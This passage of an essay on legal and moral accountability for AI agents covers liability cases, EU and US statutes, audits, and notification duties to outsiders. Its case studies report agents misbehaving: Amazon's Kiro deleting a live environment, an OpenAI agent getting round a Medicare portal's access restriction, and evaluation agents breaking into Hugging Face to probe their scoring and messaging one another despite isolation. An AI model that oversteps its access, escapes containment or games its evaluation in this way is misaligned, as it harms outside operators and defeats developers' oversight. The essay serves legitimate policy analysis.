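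The person nearest the harm can still be at fault. If the screen had warned that the file would delete 900 order histories, and Aubry had approved it to leave early, she would deserve a good share of the blame. Her blame depends on what she could see, how much time she had, whether she could refuse without trouble, and whether anybody had trained her. On the facts given here, she saw a file name and had answered more than 200 requests in an afternoon. The retailer might fairly ask her to be more careful, but dismissing her would leave the next employee with the same screen and queue.

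### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an interruption in a service that customers use to track their costs. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own programming agent, make certain changes. Kiro determined that it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval normally required. A senior employee called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable".

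Amazon rejected this account in a public statement. It attributed the interruption to "misconfigured access controls", which it called user error, not an AI problem, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It said the incident affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had inquired about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

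Amazon and the newspaper also disagree about the earlier outage. In its statement, Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. The newspaper quotes the company as attributing "both instances" to user error and adding that the second did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

The accounts of the December incident conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's statement does not specifically deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper reported the excessive permissions. The newspaper's account is mainly about what caused the outage, while Amazon's is mainly about who was at fault. Gizmodo objected that a person could have made the same error, but in this case an agent did. That is a fair point about the cause, but it leaves open whether somebody was at fault for giving the agent so much access.

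"User error" is still a doubtful description of that fault, because an engineer who has broader permissions than expected did not necessarily set them. Somebody configured the role, somebody decided that agents should have the same access as engineers, and somebody allowed changes to a live system without a second approval. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that its procedures were at least partly at fault. This was not an admission, since the company says it added safeguards because it tries to learn from every incident. Both Amazon and the newspaper's sources also have reasons to slant their accounts. Amazon sells Kiro, and the sources are anonymous employees, some of whom doubt the value of the company's AI tools.

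Amazon's retail business later had a series of outages. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a briefing note listed AI-assisted changes among the outages' characteristics and mentioned new uses of generative AI for which safeguards "are not yet fully established". The note concerns a different part of the company, but it casts some doubt on the claim that AI tools were involved in the AWS incident only by coincidence.

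Amazon was clearly accountable to AWS customers because it had built Kiro, used it and run the service that failed. Accountability is harder to assign in the retailer's case because three separate companies hold those roles.

### What courts and statutes decide

A court can decide who pays without settling who is morally to blame. The best-known case so far is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website, where a chatbot suggested that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after booking. Employees later told him that the airline did not allow this.

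The tribunal ruled for Moffatt. The law firm Lerners breaks the tribunal's reasoning into five findings: the airline owed him a duty of care, the chatbot's statement was inaccurate or misleading, the airline was negligent in making it, he relied on it, and he lost money as a result. The airline was negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate. Moffatt received $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

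The decision is famous for a passage describing Air Canada as suggesting, "in effect", that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and answered that the chatbot is just part of the airline's website. Air Canada had not explained why it should escape liability, so "in effect" marks the tribunal's inference about what the airline's position implied. The case has limited force as a precedent, because small claims decisions do not bind higher courts, and Moffatt still had to show negligence. But its reasoning extends naturally to agents, since a company that is responsible for its software's misleading statements can hardly avoid responsibility for deletions the software carries out.

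California has ruled out the "separate entity" argument by statute. *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". AB 316, the bill that added this section, became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

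AB 316 removes one defense but does not by itself make anyone liable. A person who sues for negligence must still show that the defendant failed to take ordinary care, the general rule set out in the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Defendants can also still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. The software firm may not argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can make a weaker version of Matthias's argument, that no reasonable firm would have foreseen what the agent did. Defendants may also introduce evidence of other parties' fault, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. In the retailer's case, the software firm would probably argue that the IT department was at fault.

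Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, a manufacturer has to compensate people for harm from a defective product even if it was not negligent. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software as a product. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court considers, among other factors, the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. That ability, which excused the manufacturer in Matthias's argument, can therefore count against the manufacturer under the directive.

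The directive also makes it easier to sue a chain of companies. A court can order a defendant to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover the full amount from any one of them. The companies then have to divide the liability among themselves, so the victim doesn't have to solve the problem of many hands.

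But its coverage is narrow. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. A family might have a claim against the manufacturer if an agent on a home computer destroyed their photographs, but the retailer would have no claim for its 900 order histories. The customer with the washing machine has lost proof of a purchase, so she would probably have to rely on contract, consumer or data protection law against the retailer. A manufacturer can also generally escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

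A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped people whose claims depend on proving fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Anyone who sues a deployer for carelessness in the EU therefore depends largely on national rules of proof, and may have to work out which of several companies was careless before knowing much about any of them.

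### Treating the agent like an employee

Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others. A principal, such as a company, authorises an agent, such as a sales representative, and is then generally bound by what the agent does within that authority. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* uses agency law and the economics of delegation to analyse AI agents. Human agents often know more than their principals and use their own discretion, and they may be disloyal or pass work on to others. AI agents raise all of these problems, so the analogy helps identify what can go wrong.

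It is less useful for fixing problems. The usual remedies are to tie agents' pay to good work, monitor them, and punish misconduct. A language model cannot be motivated by a commission or fined by a court, and Kolt doubts that these remedies will work well on systems that make decisions people cannot interpret, quickly and at scale.

The analogy is also risky if courts take it too literally. When a human agent exceeds his authority, the principal can sometimes refuse to be bound, and the other party can then sue the agent instead. If the retailer successfully argued that it had never authorised its AI agent to delete order histories, the customer would have nobody to sue, because the AI agent has no money and no legal existence. American law avoids this result for now. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of case law, treats computer programs as instruments of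 the people who use them. On that view, the retailer can use the limits of its AI agent's authority to help work out what went wrong, but should not be able to use them as a defence against outsiders.

### At least one accountable entity

Shavit and colleagues proposed in their 2023 white paper for OpenAI that at least one human entity be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm caused by an AI system. They argue that anyone who is sure to be held accountable for a harm has a reason to prevent it.

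The proposal is sound as a minimum but leaves a lot out. "At least one" ensures that someone is accountable but doesn't specify who. "Uncompensated" makes the proposal mostly about money. Once an insurer has paid the customer, the condition no longer applies, even if the retailer hasn't explained or changed anything. "Direct" excludes people who are harmed indirectly, such as the people collecting rental cars who were affected by the PocketOS deletion.

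Shavit and colleagues promise an accountable entity for every harm an agent does. They would have society agree on baseline practices for model developers, system deployers and users, and then find out which party departed from them when harm occurs. This works well when somebody has been careless, but it identifies nobody if everyone followed the baseline and the deletion happened anyway. To hold somebody accountable in that case, the law would have to impose liability without fault, as the Product Liability Directive does for some kinds of damage.

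The white paper came from a company that develops models, and its wording would allow the user to be the accountable entity in every case. But Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that a party can end up responsible for something it could not reasonably have prevented. They make no firm recommendation about how to divide responsibility, and suggest that it depends on the setting. If an agent makes medical diagnoses, more of the responsibility might fall on the doctor when a hospital uses it, but on the app's developer when the developer markets it directly to consumers.

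### Choosing who should answer

One way to choose is to ask who controlled the risk. Suppose a deletion like the retailer's costs 50,000 euros and happens each year to one in a hundred of the software firm's 200 customers. The expected annual loss is 500 euros per customer, or 100,000 euros in total. Building its own system for delaying deletions would cost a customer 2,000 euros a year, four times its expected loss, so it would not build one. The firm could add a delay for everyone for 20,000 euros. It has a much stronger reason to do so if it must pay for the deletions than if its customers must, unless they understand the risk well enough to pay more for a safer product.

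Holding whoever has control accountable is the best way to prevent harm, but finding out who has control can be expensive, and several parties may share it. The software firm controls the delay, the retailer controls access to order histories, and the laboratory controls the model. A customer should not have to investigate all three to get a new washing machine.

It seems unfair for the customer to bear the loss when she gained little or nothing from the agent, while the retailer saved staff time and the two technology companies earned fees. That is a reason to hold whoever profited responsible, but profit is a poor measure of each company's share of the responsibility. A laboratory may lose money on every customer while controlling much of the risk, and a retailer may profit greatly from an agent whose faults it could not detect.

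The ability to insure matters because a right to compensation is worthless against a company that cannot pay. A large provider can spread losses over many customers. A fully insured company has less reason to be careful, although an insurer may require precautions before agreeing to cover it. Insurance works best when losses occur independently. If a model update made the agents of all 200 customers delete their records in the same week, the claims would total 10 million euros, and an insurer that foresaw this might exclude such losses from the policy.

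The deployer should usually answer to outsiders first, since it chose to use the agent and is the party they can most likely identify. It should then be able to recover money from the software firm or the laboratory according to how much of the risk each controlled. This only works if the companies' contracts don't shift every loss back to the deployer, and if a small deployer has insurance or someone further up the chain is also liable. There is little case for making Aubry pay, because she had the least control, made no profit and could not have bought insurance against her employer's agent.

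### Outside auditors

Liability mostly works after someone has been harmed and complained. Outside auditors can examine a company beforehand and demand explanations that an individual customer could not get. At the retailer, an auditor might check whether the agent's actual access matched its written permissions, and test Aubry's queue with planted requests. That would have exposed the approval step as a weak safeguard before anyone relied on it for a deletion.

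An audit does not decide who pays for harm, and its value depends on whether the auditor is independent. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to avoid criticizing it. An auditor who sees only the documents the company selects can confirm that a stop procedure exists on paper, but not that it works outside office hours. If only the company's managers read the report, the audit may improve the system without making the company accountable to anyone outside it.

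Illinois's SB 315 requires the developers it covers to have outside audits from 2028. Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord can take effect sooner because it needs no legislation, and it applies to companies wherever they are based in the United States, but no court can enforce it. A signatory that dismissed its auditor after a critical report might face embarrassment and political pressure, but the dismissal would not break any law.

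Even embarrassment before a forum that can ask questions may count as a consequence under Bovens's definition, so the accord could create some accountability if the auditors' findings become public. A legal duty is more dependable because a company can't drop it when it becomes inconvenient. Neither the accord nor a legal duty applies to the retailer's own decisions about Aubry's queue. Customers and business partners could use their contracts to ask for an audit of those decisions, and an insurer could require one before it covers the agent.

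## Duties to outsiders affected by an agent's actions

A contract can give customers and business partners a right to an audit, but an agent also affects people who have no contract with the company behind it. Suppose the retailer's record-merging agent checks old addresses on a local history society's free website. It sends 5,000 searches in 17 minutes, the society's small server fails, and the site stays down until Monday. The society did not buy the agent, instruct it or agree to its searches.

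Oversight rules mostly protect people in other situations. Besides requiring human oversight, the EU AI Act gives people some rights when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. A company that uses a hiring agent must tell applicants so, and a rejected applicant can in some cases demand an explanation. Providers must also make sure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system. None of this helps the society, because nobody made a decision about it and the agent dealt with its server, not with a person. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that many such rules assume an AI system affects the world only through its human users, and that agents break this assumption. An agent on the internet can directly affect website operators, volunteers who maintain shared software, and people whose accounts are on a system it enters.

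A company that sends an agent onto the internet might owe these outsiders four things:

- Permission: the company asks before its agent enters a service, or checks that the operator allows agents.
- Identifiability: the operator can tell that a visitor is an agent and find out whose it is.
- Notification: if the agent does something it should not have done, the company tells the people affected.
- Repair: the company helps to put the damage right or pays for it.

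A company can owe one of these duties without the others. The society invites the public to search its site, so the retailer probably needed no permission for a single search. The retailer should still have told the society why the server failed, and it may owe the cost of restoring the site. But an agent that bypasses a clear refusal wrongs the site's operator even if it damages nothing.

### Whose permission counts

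A user can authorise an agent to act for her, but it is less clear whether she can authorise it to enter someone else's service. This question is central to a lawsuit between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company. With a customer's permission, the agent in Perplexity's Comet web browser can log in to the customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of covertly accessing customers' accounts, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

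Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian statute. *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) supported its case. In that decision, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their login details. A third party that continues after a cease-and-desist letter is then accessing the platform without authorisation, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon was likely to win and granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. The ban never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) explains.

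The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the reasoning as textual. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and the judges took "whoever" to mean a person and considered the agent a tool, however advanced. They also concluded that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, because its servers never communicated directly with them. In their view, the customer had accessed Amazon, because the requests came from the customer's own browser.

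Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on its anti-hacking claims, and the lower court still has to hear the case.

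Perplexity defends internet users' right to choose any AI they want. If a customer may order washing powder herself, or ask her brother to do it at her keyboard, it is hard to see why she may not ask a program. Perplexity also claims that Amazon mainly objects because agents do not look at its advertising. The judges shared some of this concern for customers, writing that a ban would "impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation of the law, under which a shop could bring a hacking claim because it disliked a particular browser.

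Amazon's best argument is that a customer can consent only for herself, and Amazon also runs the service for everyone else. It cannot easily check how safely another company's agent handles a login. If the agent orders the wrong things or leaks a password, Amazon has to deal with the returns and fraud reports. One customer's agent adds little to this work, but the burden might be substantial if a million customers used agents. This is a reasonable case for giving operators some say over agents, even if a law against hacking is the wrong way to do that.

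The ruling also depends on the requests coming from the customer's own browser. If an agent ran on its provider's servers and contacted Amazon from there, the *Facebook* decision might apply. The court did not order Amazon to serve agents, so Amazon can still try to block them or enforce its terms of use against customers.

The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the ruling may give AI developers some protection. That protection could leave outsiders worse off. Suppose a customer asks an agent to order washing powder and the agent opens a stranger's order history. Under the court's reasoning, the developer may not have accessed anything, and the customer can hardly have accessed the history intentionally. The CFAA, an anti-hacking statute, might then apply to nobody, though the stranger could still sue for negligence.

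### Being recognisable as an agent

Amazon also claims that Perplexity disguised Comet's agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. An operator can refuse or slow down only the agents it recognises, so a duty to ask permission does little unless agents must also be identifiable. If the history society could see whose agent was sending the searches, it could ask the retailer to spread them over a day and would not need to refuse the agent.

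Operators could abuse this knowledge, though. A large shop could admit its own agent and block every competitor's. This is a serious risk, but handling it through competition authorities is more open than disguising an agent's browser.

An agent reading a page open to anyone probably only needs to be identifiable. Permission matters most where the site's operator has restricted access and the user has no right to enter. Comet's users could at least log in to their own accounts, whereas nobody at OpenAI had any right to the non-public files that one of its agents opened on an Australian government portal in June 2026.

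### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, a government agency, runs an online portal with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Researchers use it to look up totals, such as national spending on a type of treatment. OpenAI had assigned an agent to research medical spending. When the portal denied it access to some information, the agent found a way around the restriction.

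Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach unacceptable and complained that OpenAI had taken far too long to report it.

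In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. They are the basis for most of this timeline, which follows Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra) | The agent fails to get non-public data from another health agency, then enters the Medicare portal and opens public and non-public files |
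| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness in the portal |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the breach |
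| 24 September | Albanese's announcement makes the breach public |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary inquiry |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a review of the case |

By the dates usually given, OpenAI sent its notice 84 days after the event, or 83 if both dates are in Australian time. OpenAI took about 55 days to record the incident and another 29 to write to anyone. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have removed most of the 29 days but none of the 55. To shorten the longer delay, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents as they acted.

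The government was also slow. It had not detected the breach itself, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why. The news then took nine days to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office. OpenAI sent its report to a poor address, but agencies also need a way to recognise reports of break-ins as urgent.

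Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry on 6 October that the response was "not good enough". KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his explanation that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to contact technical counterparts. He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties even before it fully understood an incident. It had also begun monitoring models in real time during tests, he said, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet. He said this had allowed the company to tell the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

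This is OpenAI's own account of its improvements. If the New South Wales example is accurate, notice within two days is feasible once somebody is monitoring the agents, and a developer may not need several weeks of analysis before it can say anything useful. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*.

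The Australian government has promised a new AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that do not report incidents quickly. It has not published the full review, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Albanese told reporters that companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, but the relevant recommendation is only that the government "consider" such a duty, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Parliament should see a bill in 2027.

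### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face was attacked from 11 to 13 July 2026. It detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI disclosed its role later that month.

Hugging Face could do this because it is a technology company with security staff. Its announcement may have protected others too. OpenAI began reviewing its past training runs after this attack and found the Medicare breach that way. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or kept quiet, Services Australia might have learned about its own breach much later or not at all.

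OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. METR found that the agents in the evaluation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own logs, which recorded only what reached its systems.

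METR also concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how their test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. This corrected an early explanation from an expert quoted by the science news service Scimex, who had compared the system to a student trying to cheat because it broke in to get the solution to its test. If developers had put the answers out of the agents' reach, the apparent reason for the attack would have remained.

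An outside investigator is useful because it can test a developer's account of its own failure, and the developer has an interest in how people understand that failure. But METR's report came more than six weeks after the attack, and Hugging Face needed to know much sooner what the intruders had touched. The injured party therefore still needs notice before such an investigation is finished.

### Training, testing and internal use

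Both break-ins began in OpenAI's internal work, not in a customer's ordinary use of a product. The Australian cases happened "during internal training and evaluation", according to Kwon's opening statement in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The Medicare agent ran on an unreleased model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The attack on Hugging Face began during an evaluation of hacking ability, in an environment OpenAI had intended to be closed.

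The EU AI Act mostly regulates systems and models that somebody has placed on the market or put into service. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point, which may cover a laboratory that is still training a new model. But "put into service" can include a company's use of its own system, so the high-risk rules could apply to a retailer that builds a hiring agent and uses it only internally.

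The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The Medicare agent used the live internet, so a regulator could argue that its run would have counted as such testing had it taken place in the EU. OpenAI could reply that the run was an exercise for an experimental model that had no intended purpose yet. The Hugging Face agents are even harder to classify, because their test reached the real world only because its containment failed.

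Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have extra duties under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, including assessing risks from a model's development. This gives the EU's AI Office some basis for asking about training. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A breach by such a model could lead to a dispute about whether the duties had begun.

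California's SB 53 avoids much of this problem. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than a certain amount of computing power, whether or not they have released it. Large developers must also summarize for the state any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of these models. The obstacle in California is that an incident has to be very serious before anybody must report it.

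The duties proposed in Australia would start even earlier. One would require companies to maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment, according to Bot Mutiny. A possible new offence would apply if a company develops a model that engages in harmful conduct and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to ..." even if the model is not on sale.

Exempting research from product rules is reasonable while an agent stays inside a closed test, because a developer has to let a model fail to find its faults and would gain little from filing a report each time an agent deleted a fake database. That reasoning no longer applies when the agent reaches a real database. The intrusion at Services Australia was the same whether the agent was on sale or in training, and an agent in training may have fewer safeguards. A rule that applied once an agent affected a system outside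 the developer's control would exempt closed tests and still cover both break-ins.

A developer cannot report an escape it does not know about, but a deadline that runs only from discovery gives developers a reason not to look for escapes. The law would need to combine the deadline with a duty to monitor any test from which an agent could reach the internet.

### Who must be told, and how fast

Several laws already require companies to report incidents. They mostly require reports to a public authority:

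| Rule | Who must be told | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73: serious incidents with high-risk systems | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | Normally within 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| AI Act, Article 55: serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
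| California's SB 53: critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027: critical safety incidents | The state | Within 72 hours |
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34: breaches of personal data | The data protection authority, and the people concerned if the risk to them is high | Authority: within 72 hours where feasible; people: without undue delay |

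Only the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally requires anyone to tell the people harmed by a breach, and that duty falls on the organisation in charge of the data. If the Medicare case had happened in Europe and involved patient records, the health agency would have had to warn patients about a breach it had not noticed. The breach rules would probably not have required the agent's developer to warn the agency.

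The GDPR works better for the retailer's emails, because the retailer controls the customer data and knows who received it. If the agent sends ten customers' details to strangers, the retailer has 72 hours to tell the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It has to tell Joy Okafor only if the risk to her is high. A stranger learning her old address may not meet that threshold, but a violent former partner learning her new address would. The history society would get no notice under any of these rules, since the agent only took a small website offline and exposed no personal data.

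Most of the AI rules also require far more serious harm than the Medicare breach caused. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophic risk that materialises. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack might fall under that provision, depending on what the agents did to escape, but viewing aggregate health statistics, as in the Medicare breach, almost certainly would not.

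The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Medicare breach probably would not meet that definition either. A developer could therefore comply with all the AI-specific rules in the table without informing Services Australia. New York's shorter deadline would not change this, because it applies to reports to the state, not to the portal's owner.

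### The case for a general duty to notify

The strongest reason for a general duty is that the developer may be the only party who knows what the agent did. Anyone else could have used the weakness in Services Australia's portal during the 84 days, and the agency could not fix it because it did not know the weakness existed. If nobody told the history society what had happened, it would probably blame its hosting company and pay for a bigger server.

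Leaving developers to decide whether to disclose incidents has not worked well. A group of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in 2026, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so. It also said that the industry lacks a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour during training, evaluation and deployment, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

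Anyone whose AI agents take over a website should tell its owner, even though there is no standard for doing so, and there is a good case for writing one. OpenAI and Anthropic have told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to notify, and acknowledged that notification is currently at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

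A badly drafted duty to notify could produce so many notices that recipients miss the important ones. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If one in a million of two billion runs did something odd on an outside website, OpenAI would have 2,000 notices to send, many of them pointless. Officials initially listed three other Australian sites that the agents might have interacted with, and Marles reported that those interactions appeared entirely normal. Services Australia took a day and a half to notice one email and four more days to verify its contents, and it would have coped worse with fifty emails.

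The duty to notify therefore needs a threshold. A developer or deployer could be required to notify an outsider when its agent gets past a refusal or other access control, obtains non-public information, changes or deletes something without permission, or interrupts a service. This would cover the cases involving the Medicare portal, Hugging Face and the history society, but not a case where an agent read a public page in an unexpected order. The threshold should not depend on the developer's estimate of the harm, because the outsider usually knows better what its files are worth.

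Public notices can also reveal weaknesses. If OpenAI had published the details of the Medicare breach in August, it would have told criminals about the portal before Services Australia could repair it. A developer could avoid this by first telling the operator privately, giving a regulator the same information, and publishing an account after the repair. The wait should have a limit, since an operator may prefer that nobody ever hears of its poor security.

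An early notice may also be wrong about what the agent did, and a false alarm can waste the time of a small organisation's only technician. The GDPR deals with this by allowing companies to supply information in stages. OpenAI could similarly have told Services Australia in August that an agent had entered the portal, then sent the technical evidence when it was ready. Kwon himself told the inquiry that it is better to inform people "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times.

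Companies may stay silent because a notice is also evidence against them. The Australian review recommended exploring protections for those who report incidents and near misses, modelled on existing limits on how the government may use such reports. Such protection is sensible if it prevents a regulator from punishing a company merely for coming forward, but it would go too far if it also stopped the injured party from using the notice to claim its losses.

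### Repair without a contract

Even a minor breach creates work for the outsider. Australia set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation, and the minister responsible asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer system. The agent had also created a small test file on the server, so somebody had to establish that it had left nothing else behind. OpenAI offered to brief the agency's security team and supply evidence. This offer is a form of repair, because an operator that knows which files an agent opened does not have to treat every file as suspect.

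Compensation law often serves organisations poorly. The EU's new product liability rules do not cover them, and a negligence lawsuit can cost far more than a small operator has lost. If the history society spends 300 euros on getting its website back, it will not sue a retailer, let alone a laboratory in another country. The society would benefit more from a notice that named a contact person and offered to cover reasonable repair costs than from a right to sue that it cannot afford to use.
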